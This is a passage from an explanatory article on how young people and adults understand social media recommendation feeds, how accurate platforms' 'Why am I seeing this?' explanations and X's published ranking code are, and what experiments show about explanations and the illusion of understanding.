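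Most of the Dutch pupils never mentioned other people's behaviour. The few who did said they saw posts that were popular with many people or with people they knew. Teenagers in the German study noticed similar things, and one recognised the algorithm because it showed her things that she and her friends shared and talked about. But none of these descriptions quite captures how a feed predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of strangers with similar histories. A user who doesn't know this can easily assume that every recommendation is a response to something they did.

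Adolescents may also assume their feed shows the world as it is. De Groot and colleagues had pupils look up a controversial subject on their own phones. A 12-year-old girl who described herself as more pro-Palestinian said she never saw posts from people who supported Israel because not much happened there. The researchers also told pupils two stories about people whose opinions had grown apart because of what each saw online. Only one pair of pupils recognised that seeing only a selection of opinions might affect a person's own views.

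In the German survey, by contrast, 76% correctly said that algorithms can lead to people mainly seeing content close to their own opinion. The two samples differed in age and schooling, but the tasks differed too. It is easier to agree with a general statement about algorithms than to consider what is missing from one's own feed. All the Dutch pupils could describe how their actions changed their feeds, yet most believed that they saw a variety of opinions. Some may have been right, since the researchers did not measure how varied the feeds were.

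### Two studies that seem to disagree

Nyhan and colleagues found that Irish teenagers had a strong awareness of how recommendation systems operate, while Alatassi and colleagues found that young Germans had limited knowledge of how TikTok collects and processes data. These findings appear to conflict on whether young people understand their feeds.

The Irish and German findings seem to conflict mostly because the teams asked about different things. The Irish findings concern likes, clicks, watch time and advertising revenue, while the German finding concerns the personal data that TikTok gathers and what it does with them. Alatassi and colleagues also report that participants had become highly aware of recommendations on TikTok by using the app. The same teenager could know how to train a feed without knowing what else TikTok records.

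The methods may have widened the gap. Nyhan and colleagues ran five two-hour sessions in schools, starting discussion with videos and short scenarios, such as someone opening TikTok for one video and losing an hour. Pupils first thought alone, then talked in small groups and wrote their ideas on sticky notes. Most of the data came from these notes and the facilitators' records. This is a good way to collect what a class knows between them, but some of what it collects may be known to only a few pupils.

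Suppose only one pupil in five knows that watch time affects recommendations. If these pupils are spread randomly across sessions, the chance that at least one person in a session of 17 knows it is 1 − 0.8¹⁷, or about 98%. In a group of five, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Once a pupil who knows this has spoken, others may agree or write it down too.

The Leibniz groups had about five members each, and the researchers later interviewed 12 of the participants individually. Participants could download their own TikTok data beforehand, and the researchers charted selected data to discuss with them. Someone looking at a chart of their own data can't borrow a classmate's answer, so this method is more likely to expose what they don't know.

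The difference in age probably doesn't explain the results. The Leibniz participants were older on average, and the researchers found that understanding improved with age. If age were the main influence, the German group should have seemed better informed than the Irish one.

The studies disagree about how deliberately young people steer their feeds. Many Irish pupils said that they actively trained the algorithm, whereas Alatassi and colleagues found that people mostly used TikTok's features without meaning to control anything. Wendt and colleagues found support for both. In their diaries, teenagers often described liking or ignoring videos to change what came next. In the survey, though, the most common reaction to a recommendation was to scroll on, which averaged 2.95 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (very often), compared with 1.95 for liking and 1.00 for changing privacy settings. Teenagers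 may train their feeds now and then but otherwise scroll without much thought, and a workshop about algorithms is likely to remind them of the training.

### The feed as a mirror

Some teenagers see personalised content as a reliable reflection of themselves, according to interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds that a researcher describes in The Conversation. The researcher carried out the interviews together with John Seberger and Afsaneh Razi of Drexel University. The teenagers liked the reflection they saw. They preferred social media completely customised for them and thought algorithms such as TikTok's had become good enough to customise it accurately.

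When a video did not fit their idea of themselves, the adolescents treated it as an anomaly. Some blamed a glitch, while others thought they must have accidentally interacted with something similar. One recalled doing so with a post about a television show "without actually realizing". They scrolled past these videos and hoped never to see them again. They did not think recommendations of "nasty" or extremely masculine content reflected anything about them, nor did they look for the cause in their own behaviour.

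An accidental interaction is a good explanation for an odd recommendation, and scrolling past quickly is a sensible response. But teenagers who explain away every mismatch will never find evidence against the idea that their feed mirrors who they are. A girl who likes running might see 40 videos about running and two about extreme dieting, and take the 40 as proof that TikTok knows her and the two as a glitch. But the same system picked all 42, and it may have picked the dieting videos because other people who watch running videos also watch those. She is right that the two videos reveal little about who she is, but she has less reason to think the other 40 reveal a lot, since they too are predictions of what she will watch.

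The teenagers in these interviews knew that their scrolling habits shaped the feed, but were largely unaware of or unconcerned about the data platforms gather across apps. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025) shows people the interests that software infers from their viewing history. Tools like this are meant to make such inferences easier to examine.

The Munich teenagers were less comfortable with what they saw. One 16-year-old girl said her For You page was full of people who matched an ideal of beauty, which made her think everyone looked like that, though she had since concluded that this was false. She also wrote in her diary that after she liked a sad video, TikTok showed her mostly sad ones, and that she felt sluggish that afternoon and was meaner to her siblings. She was judging whether the feed portrayed other people accurately and how it affected her mood. These questions are separate from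 whether it reflects her own tastes, so a person can think that a feed matches their tastes very well and still misleads them about other people.

Adolescents in the German survey also held mixed views. They rated algorithmic recommendations as slightly more good than bad (3.21 out of 5), but agreed more strongly that algorithms manipulate people (3.68). A teenager who likes a feed may therefore still see something wrong with it.

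The article in The Conversation argues that teenagers are wrong to believe they can scroll past the risks to their identity. This claim goes beyond the interviews and draws on other research about self-image and mental health. Interviews can show what teenagers believe about their feeds, but not whether the feeds have changed how they see themselves.

### Children under 13

Researchers know less about younger children. Ernst (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic recommendations*, held 26 focus groups with primary school children in Switzerland about the videos YouTube recommends. The children's reasoning was fairly complex and covered how recommendations are connected, how they draw people in emotionally and what commercial purposes they serve. Ernst concludes that the children were generally aware of recommendation systems, could partly explain how they worked and had begun to view them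 critically.

This is more than one might expect from children too young for most social media accounts. However, focus groups have the same weakness here as in the Irish schools, because one well-informed child can supply an idea that the others take up. The findings show that some children of primary school age can reason about why a video appears, but not how many can or at what age they start.

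One of the two 12-year-olds in the Dutch study was the girl who thought little was happening in Israel. Her answer doesn't contradict Ernst's findings, because a child might know that YouTube recommends videos to make money and still assume that a feed about a war shows everything happening in it.

### Whether age makes the difference

There is some evidence that adolescents' understanding of feeds improves with age. Alatassi and colleagues found age-related differences in what participants knew about the factors that influence TikTok's recommendations, and according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, participants understood the platform better as they got older. This may be because they become better at abstract reasoning and at imagining what other people see, but a 23-year-old has usually also had more years of schooling and more years on social media than a 16-year-old. With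 31 participants, the researchers couldn't separate these influences.

The much larger German survey found almost no difference with age, though it covered a narrower range of ages. Awareness scores averaged 3.91 at ages 14 and 15 and 3.92 at ages 16 and 17. With about 300 people in each group, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about a tenth of a point in either direction. The true-or-false test showed no significant age difference either. Understanding could still improve before 14 or after 17, or in ways these questions did not measure, such as noticing what is missing from one's own feed.

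In the same survey, adolescents on the most academic track scored slightly higher on awareness (3.99) than those on the least academic (3.81), a larger gap than age could plausibly account for. Yet Wendt and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups on the true-or-false test. Among German adults, by contrast, education was the clearest predictor of knowledge. The knowledge gap may develop after people leave school, or the test's eight questions may be too few to reveal it. The least academic group also had the most positive attitudes towards algorithms.

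Experience is hard to separate from age because the two usually increase together. De Groot and colleagues cite research in which the frequency and variety of people's experience with algorithms predicted awareness better than age or education did. This seems to conflict with the German scale for adults, on which daily internet use had almost no connection with knowledge, but the measures differ. Someone who spends four hours a day on TikTok has frequent but not varied experience, and may become very aware of the For You page without learning how other feeds work.

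De Groot and colleagues cautioned against attributing their pupils' lack of reflection to age, because they had no adults for comparison and other research suggests that adults also find it hard to apply what they know about one app to another. They suggested instead that the pupils reflected little because they grew up with apps that supply videos without being asked. Most of the pupils said they rarely searched for anything on social media and just looked at what came up. If this explanation is right, a 40-year-old who used only TikTok might think about feeds in much the same way.

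The same caution applies to the mirror interviews, which included only teenagers. Teenagers could be especially inclined to look for themselves in a feed, because adolescence is an important time for forming an identity. But the Leibniz participants, some in their twenties, also described TikTok's algorithm as a personal companion that recognised their preferences. We can't tell from these studies whether teenagers are more likely than their parents to see a feed as a mirror of themselves.

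Older teenagers don't always understand algorithms better than younger ones. The only 14-year-old in the Munich discussions gave one of the clearest accounts of how a feed can mislead. She explained that someone who likes a video claiming that the Earth is flat will see many people who agree, and may conclude that so many people must be right, without realising how few they are compared with everyone else. Several older participants had trouble saying what an algorithm was.

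Researchers could estimate the effect of schooling by comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in their education. For now, schools may teach too little about algorithms for such a study to detect an effect. In slides on the German survey, Wendt and colleagues report that 13% of adolescents often or very often talked to teachers about algorithms or AI, and 32% never did. The figures for talking to parents were almost identical. A 15-year-old in Munich said that his teachers use the word "algorithm" in passing and nobody asks what it means.

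## What platforms tell users, and whether it is accurate

Schools teach little about recommendation feeds, and many adults left school before these feeds existed. The explanations inside the apps may therefore be the only ones many people ever get from someone who knows how the system works. An item-level explanation gives a reason for one recommendation, such as "You liked similar videos". A system-level explanation describes how a feed ranks content, usually in a help page or terms of service.

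### Labels, panels, lists and help pages

Platforms put labels such as "Sponsored" or "Suggested for you" beside posts, where users can read them without effort as they scroll. A label has room for only a few words, so it usually identifies the kind of post but doesn't explain why this particular user is seeing it.

Panels with titles like "Why am I seeing this?" give a reason, but users have to open them. TikTok began rolling out its version behind a question-mark icon on 20 December 2022, according to the magazine Dazed. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026), an inventory of explanations on six platforms, found that users needed a median of two actions to reach explanations in menus and panels.

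The reasons in these panels can be hard to interpret. A reporter for the news site dot.LA opened TikTok's panel and found only "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The reporter often sent recipes to friends, so "similar" might have meant recipes, but it might also have meant videos with the same Christmas song or about as many likes. It might instead have meant videos watched by many of the same people, since feeds also match videos that way.

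Some platforms also list the interests they have inferred about a user, usually in the settings. Guo and Wei found that the settings took a median of four actions to reach. An entry such as "cars" doesn't show what led to it or how much it affects the feed. The TikTok user who began seeing car videos after getting together with a car lover could not tell from this entry whether the cause was the relationship or a visit to the partner's page. A list of topics can also only approximate the unnamed attributes the software uses.

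Help pages and other documents were the hardest to reach, at a median of five actions. Everyone reads the same text, so it can't explain why someone was shown a particular video, and it is often vague. When TikTok announced its panel, it described ranking videos by "a combination of factors based on your activity on our app" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*), which is true of almost any recommendation feed. Meta's pages on Facebook and Instagram are far more specific and list individual predictions and inputs. But even a complete list of predictions can leave out the most important information, which is how much each one counts. The hypothetical platform that ranked videos A and B could announce that it predicts finishing, liking and commenting, and readers still wouldn't know that it counts a comment ten times as much as a finished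 view.

Many technology and social media companies also publish regular transparency reports. CDT (2022), a US digital rights organisation, cited a count of 88 such companies by July 2021. Their reports mainly covered content moderation and government requests for data, and rarely discussed recommendation algorithms.

### Published code

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. Anyone can download the code from GitHub, but reading it takes programming skill and a lot of time. X has left out different parts in different releases.

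In 2023, X, then called Twitter, published the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In January 2026, X withheld the weights "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said such releases give a pretence of transparency because nobody can use them to audit the feed.

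X filled some of these gaps later in the year. It added a small trained model in May, and on 13 August it released working weights and the code that filters posts, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site. The release showed that copying a link to a post was worth 40 likes, which few people could have guessed from their own feeds.

Published weights go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick lists five successive weights for a predicted tap on "Not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. A like had a weight of 0.708 by December, so a 1% chance of "Not interested" cancelled out a 79% chance of a like. Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so this is an unofficial reading of the code.

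Readers of the code also have to trust that X runs what it publishes. This matters because critics have accused X's owner, Elon Musk, of boosting his own posts and those of people who share his views, as Leibniz-HBI notes. Mick found code that labels posts that push people to reply, and X's description says that predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of these posts. But one switch was missing from the public files, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

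With the August release, X also introduced a tool for people who post. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes an "Under the Hood" page in the app's settings, where users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of statistics. The file shows whether X applied any labels to their account or posts during the past calendar month. Someone who suspects X of holding back their posts may find a label there. If there is none, they still won't know whether the system predicted that few people would be interested in their posts. People who mostly read posts don't qualify, and the file wouldn't explain their feeds.

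### How a true explanation can mislead

Suppose the user who saw video B first opens the panel and finds "You like similar videos". This is true, since the user has liked many videos of the same kind, but the points each video earned from each prediction show that B came first for a different reason.

| | Finishing | Liking | Commenting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
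| Video B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| B's lead over A | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

The predicted likes favoured A. If the platform ignored likes, B would still win, by 1.00 to 0.70. If it ignored comments, A would win by 0.85 to 0.60.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system did. "You like similar videos" can be accurate as a statement about the user but has low fidelity as an explanation of the ranking, because the platform could say the same about a similar video that it ranked lower.

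Every short explanation leaves something out, but the panel's most obvious fault is that it omits the predicted comments, which decided the order. A user who hates B needs to know that predicted comments affect the order before writing an angry one.

Adding detail can create a different fault, false specificity, which means naming a more definite cause than the system had. If the panel read "Because you liked a video about parking disputes on Tuesday", it would look more informative, but Tuesday's like may have made no noticeable difference to the 6% chance of a comment. That figure came from the user's whole history and the behaviour of many other people. A user who believed the explanation might undo the like, expecting the videos to stop, and keep seeing them.

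An explanation can also attribute a ranking to the user's choices when the platform's weights decided it. "You like similar videos" implies that B came first because of the user's taste, but the same user would have seen A first if the weight on comments had been below 5. The predictions were based partly on the user's behaviour, but people at the company chose that weight.

### The audit of TikTok's explanations

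Outsiders can't normally see the calculation behind a recommendation, so they can't measure an explanation's fidelity directly. If they know everything the account has done, they can at least check whether the explanation is true. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) did this for TikTok in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They used a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run automated accounts and record what the platform shows them.

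Mousavi and colleagues set some accounts not to engage with videos and others to like videos, share them or follow their creators, according to a summary of the audit in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). They collected a large set of recommended videos, with TikTok's explanations where it gave any. They then compared the explanations with the accounts' behaviour and with information about each video, to judge how accurate and comprehensive the explanations were.

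TikTok's explanations always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". A reason like that may be true, but it applies equally to everyone in the country and to every other popular video there. Many of the other reasons did not fit what the accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

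The 34% figure covers only one kind of plainly false statement, so low fidelity may have been more common than that. If an account had liked cooking videos and TikTok gave the reason "You liked similar videos", the researchers could confirm the likes but could not tell whether they had affected the ranking. The panel on video B would have passed the researchers' check.

It is unclear why TikTok gave false reasons so often. It may have used "commented" loosely to cover any sign of interest, or taken the reason from the behaviour of similar users. The software that wrote the explanations may also have worked separately from the software that ranked the videos. Whatever the cause, the explanations would have misled users who opened the panel about which of their actions affected their recommendations.

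Using automated accounts is a weakness because TikTok may treat them differently from people. Mosnar and colleagues ran their own automated accounts, later requested the data TikTok held on them, and found signs that TikTok had disregarded some likes and follows. If so, the explanation "You liked similar videos" could be true even though the likes had no effect. But disregarding an account's actions would not explain why TikTok credited one account with comments it never made.

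### Whether anyone has repeated the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit of TikTok's explanations, although several teams have since tested other parts of the feed. Mosnar and colleagues re-ran earlier TikTok experiments in January and February 2025, but they used only some of Mousavi and colleagues' measures and applied them to the recommendations, not the explanations. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), a later audit by a team that included two of the original researchers, also examined what TikTok recommends. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how far users can influence the feed. The think tank ISD cites the false comment explanations as a failure of transparency, but its source is the 2024 audit.

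The 34% therefore describes TikTok in early 2024 at the latest. The company may have corrected the fault since then, or the fault may have become worse. Mosnar and colleagues found that the results of TikTok audits often hold only for a short time. Earlier audits had found that following or liking influenced the feed most, but in 2025 watching had the most influence. Even this change is uncertain, because TikTok may not have registered all the accounts' likes and follows, and a different measure could produce completely different findings. Replicating the experiments took about nine person-months, which may be one reason nobody has done the same for the explanations.

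The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo independent audits that cover how they explain their feeds. These auditors have more access than academics. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the audit reports on Facebook and Instagram had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users. The reports also did not address how people experience the controls over recommendations. An auditor can confirm that an explanation exists without checking it against the ranking of any particular post.

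Outside researchers can't verify platforms' explanations without help from the companies. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*, Carolina Are of Northumbria University said that "a lot of auditing is conjecture" and argued that no third-party audit can succeed unless platforms are open with auditors. To check whether explanations match how the system chose its recommendations, auditors would need the platform to provide the predictions, weights and adjustments behind a sample of recommendations, along with the explanation it showed for each.

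### How often users come across an explanation

For their inventory, Guo and Wei took screenshots of the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, and recorded the steps to each explanation. They collected 210 "transparency cues", which are parts of an app that explain a platform's decision, link to more information or let the user respond. Some concerned recommendations, while others concerned advertising or governance, such as the removal of posts.

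| Share of cues that | Recommendations (114 cues) | Advertising (67 cues) | Governance (29 cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the content | 9% | 36% | 14% |
| Led to a checkable record | 7% | 25% | 14% |
| Offered a way to challenge the decision | 2% | 0% | 31% |

A checkable record here means a history, a log or a public archive, such as a library of adverts. Advertising did better than recommendations partly because platforms have had longer to build archives of adverts and develop standard labels for them. Of the 210 cues, 41% gave a reason but only 13% described how the system works.

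Guo and Wei call this pattern "compliance by displacement". A platform can truthfully say it explains its feed while keeping the explanations several taps away from the posts they explain.

The 9% is a share of the cues that the researchers found, not of recommended posts, so a label that appears on thousands of posts may count no more than a settings page that hardly anyone opens. The researchers do not date their screenshots or report how often two people classified the same cue the same way. Their results combine the six platforms, which could hide large differences between them. Guo and Wei describe the counts as snapshots because apps vary by region, device and account. They did not test whether the explanations were accurate or whether users understood them.

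In *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 adult social media users in the United States online and collected screenshots and descriptions of the transparency cues in their feeds. Most of these cues referred to the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or sponsorship. In their written answers, users criticised algorithms and called for more transparency.

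Cues about what users and their contacts have done may well be true, but they leave out what the platform chose to reward. The survey did not compare the cues with the actual rankings, so it can't show how many were misleading. It also can't show how many cues people notice in ordinary use, because participants were asked to look for them.

### The case for simple explanations

People have little time to read explanations. The TikTok users studied by Masood and colleagues saw an average of 332 videos a day, so reading an explanation of each for five seconds would take nearly 28 minutes a day. Most people would probably want an explanation only when a recommendation surprised them, and even then few would want to read the fifteen probabilities that X estimates for each post.

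Full detail can also help people game the ranking, a risk the Knight First Amendment Institute raised when Twitter published its code in 2023. Two weeks after X released its weights in August 2026, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians and marketers about video, "reply loops" and penalties for links. If creators seek replies because replies earn a high score, a reply becomes weaker evidence that people value the post. X labels posts that push people to reply, which suggests that it takes this problem seriously.

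People try to game the algorithm even when its weights are secret. In January, when X was withholding its weights, users posted advice on how to rank higher, and one of these posts drew more than 350,000 views. Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from the code X had released. The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep exact weights and spam rules private, but a weaker reason not to tell a viewer that B ranked first because of its predicted comments.

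Another reason explanations are short is that the systems are complex. Thickstun argues that as neural networks take over more of the ranking, even the engineers who work on these systems understand less of how they rank content. A panel can't fully explain the 6% chance of a comment on video B, but the platform knows that figure and the weight it gave comments. It could tell the user, "We expect you to comment on this, and we rank videos higher when we expect comments." This message is short and doesn't reveal the exact weight. It omits a lot, including how B got past the first rough selection, but it explains why B ranked above A and makes the company's part in the decision clear.

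A longer explanation could easily be less accurate than this one. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that platforms could produce more detailed explanations with their method, which looks for links between a recommended video and the user's earlier behaviour. But a link such as a shared hashtag may be a coincidence, in which case presenting it as the reason would give users a specific but false explanation. TikTok could check each link against its own ranking data before showing it to users.

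## How explanations change what people believe

An accurate explanation does little good if it doesn't change what people believe. Two early studies of Facebook's News Feed examined how beliefs change, one by showing people which of their friends' posts the software had left out, and the other by having people read explanations of how the software worked.

### Seeing the missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users aged 18 to 64 in and around Champaign, Illinois. All but one used Facebook every day. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend named Sarah had shared a public post, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. From the answers to this and similar questions, they concluded that 25 of the 40, or 62.5%, did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These people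 thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. Even with a random sample of 40, the margin of error on that percentage would be about 15 percentage points either way.

Most of the 15 participants who knew about the filtering had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others, and seven reasoned that there was too much on Facebook for a feed to show it all. How long people had used the site made no noticeable difference to whether they knew. But all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached.

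The researchers then showed everyone FeedVis, a program they had built for the study. One column showed everything the person's friends had posted over a week or less, and the other showed only the posts that had appeared in the person's feed. Another screen sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared.

Fifteen of the 25 participants who hadn't known about the filtering were very surprised by how long the full column was. One of them compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix". Nineteen of all 40 participants, including some who already knew about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry. People were most upset when the missing posts were from close friends and family. Nine thought it wasn't Facebook's place to decide what they saw.

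Eleven people discovered they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in their feed never posted. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and others believed friends had deliberately hidden posts from them. One woman had never seen a particular friend post anything and had taken this to mean they weren't close.

FeedVis could correct these beliefs because it showed participants the friend's posts. Participants became aware of the filtering and gained some strong evidence about their friends, but they still had to guess at the rules because FeedVis could not show why Facebook had left the posts out.

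Much of the anger faded during the session. Many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes and exchanges between other people, and 21 participants came to appreciate the filtering. When participants could rearrange the results, they moved an average of 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", but 43% of friends between categories. People may feel that a brother belongs at the top of their feed even if they don't want to read most of his posts.

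Two to six months later, the researchers emailed all 40 participants and 30 replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One person felt less snubbed when a post got little response, knowing that many friends had probably never seen it. The woman who had misjudged her friendship had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

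Twenty-one of the 30 said they had started trying to influence what they saw, by changing settings or being more careful about what they liked. A few also tried to get their own posts into more feeds, for example by liking those posts themselves. Nothing in FeedVis showed that this would work, so some participants who had given up a false belief about friends now held an untested belief about the algorithm.

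Eslami and colleagues had no control group and relied on participants' own reports of what they did afterwards. The ten who did not reply may have reacted differently. Participants had also spent one to three hours discussing their feeds with a researcher, a far more thorough introduction than a panel in an app can offer.

The same demonstration would be hard to repeat on TikTok. In 2015 an unfiltered Facebook feed was easy to define, because it contained everything a person's friends and followed pages had posted. TikTok's For You feed can draw on almost any public video, so the column of missing posts would have to include nearly all of them.

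### Reading about the News Feed

In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) tested different ways of explaining the News Feed algorithm in an online experiment. Every kind of explanation made participants more aware of how the system works. The explanations also helped participants decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less useful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

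One likely reason is that these judgements need different kinds of evidence. Someone who learns that a platform ranks videos higher when it expects comments can conclude that the feed favours arguments, and that commenting has consequences. But they can't tell whether a 6% chance of a comment was a good estimate for video B, or whether the platform would treat a similar video the same way. They would need many examples to judge either. FeedVis users, by contrast, had hundreds of examples but no rule.

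People's prior beliefs also matter. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that transparency helped people who had no idea how a system worked, but could undermine the confidence of those who already had a theory, because they fixated on the system's flaws. Many users of recommendation feeds have a folk theory of how the feed works, so an explanation may often make them less confident. That could be an improvement if the theory was wrong, but it would count as a failure on a questionnaire that measured only whether people felt they understood the feed.

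### Newer experiments with films and news

Language models can write a separate explanation for every recommendation. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested this with a film recommender at the University of Mons in Belgium. First, 440 students and staff rated ten films each. The system then treated each person as a mixture of five types of viewer and predicted their rating of a film as follows:

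predicted rating = sum of (share of viewer type × that type's rating)

Suppose a person is 70% a type that would give *Jurassic Park* 5 out of 5 and 30% a type that would give it 3. The predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. The system picked three films for each person from up to 20 with high predicted ratings, partly at random so that it wouldn't recommend the same few films to everyone.

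In the second stage, 326 of the participants judged their recommendations. One group saw no explanations. For the other three groups, a language model wrote explanations of up to two sentences, based on the viewer types, the films the person had liked, or both.

| Material for the explanation | How it relates to the system | What readers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer types | Closest to the actual calculation | Often found it vague or generic |
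| Films the person had liked | The system does not compare films this way | Rated it clearer than the first kind |
| Both | Mixed | Least satisfied; some could not follow the links between films |

People whose explanation mentioned films they had liked agreed more strongly that it helped them understand why they got the recommendation and, broadly, how the system works. The differences were small or negligible, but the less faithful explanation scored slightly higher on transparency than the more faithful one. Manderlier and colleagues suggest that readers found the familiar titles easier to relate to.

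The contrast in fidelity was weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had told the language model not to mention the viewer types' weights or the mathematics. One "faithful" explanation recommended *Jurassic Park* for its epic action and its reflections on human ambition. Readers couldn't tell from this that the system averages the tastes of five types of viewer, and the researchers didn't instruct the model to mention the averaging in the other explanations either. Yet in every group that received explanations, the median response to the statement about understanding how the system works was "somewhat agree".

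The experiment asked people how well they understood the system but never tested their understanding. Wang's (2026) University of Amsterdam thesis, *Is explanation the cure?*, measured both felt and objective understanding. One of its experiments used a film recommender to compare explanations of a particular recommendation, explanations of the system in general, and explanations that covered both. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), an article clearly about the same experiment, reports 277 participants.

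Joint explanations produced the best understanding on both measures, and neither of the other two kinds was clearly better than the other. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at joint explanations for longer, and that those who looked longer tended to understand more. Social media platforms usually keep the two kinds of explanation in separate places, so someone who reads only the panel gets half of the combination that worked best. Participants in front of an eye-tracker also probably paid more attention to the explanations than people would in everyday use.

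In Wang's second experiment, with a news recommender, joint explanations again improved understanding compared with no explanation, but mainly for people who already knew more about AI, were more skilled with it and viewed it more positively. If the same is true of feeds, explanations could raise average understanding while widening the gap between more and less knowledgeable users.

A study of social media explanations fits this pattern, although it measured opinions rather than comprehension. In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) had 120 people judge "Why am I seeing this?" explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants with greater algorithm literacy rated the explanations more favourably, and literacy mattered more than which platform or style they saw. These participants may have learned more from the explanations or simply recognised what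 they already knew. Manderlier and colleagues cite an experiment on adolescents by Ooge and colleagues, but the result they report concerns trust in educational recommendations.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Meyers, Budge and colleagues give the example of a zipper, which most people feel they understand but few can explain in as much detail as they expect.

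The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

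Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* illustrates this with someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks how it works. They want instructions, and an answer about radio waves would be useless to them. Similarly, a teenager who can reliably get more football videos may feel that they understand TikTok until someone asks them to explain more than "it shows me what I like".

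Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of an algorithm. Participants played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI system's prediction of how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. In the explained version, colours showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The researchers ran the study online with 107 people and by supervised video call with another 40.

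| Stage | Felt understanding online (out of 7) | Felt understanding under supervision (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not included |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI system works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After trying to predict its decisions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

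The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked people to choose among five ranges of risk, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three loans. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.9 right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The online group averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

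Writing an explanation lowered the confidence of the supervised group but had little effect on the online group, who spent less than half as long exploring the system. Most online participants seem to have noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw their wrong answers. Recommendation feeds rarely give users that kind of feedback.

The study can't show how much the explanations helped, because every participant had seen them before taking the prediction test. Some of the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may also have come from participants spending more time with the loans. A comparison group that took the test without seeing explanations would have shown how much the explanations contributed to both results.

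### Whether short explanations feed the illusion

Explanations of algorithms can create a false sense of understanding, but the clearest evidence comes from outside social media. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed they could look up an explanation, even if they never read it. The belief made them feel empowered, and they relied on the algorithm more than they had reason to. A "Why am I seeing this?" button might therefore make users feel better informed even when they don't press it.

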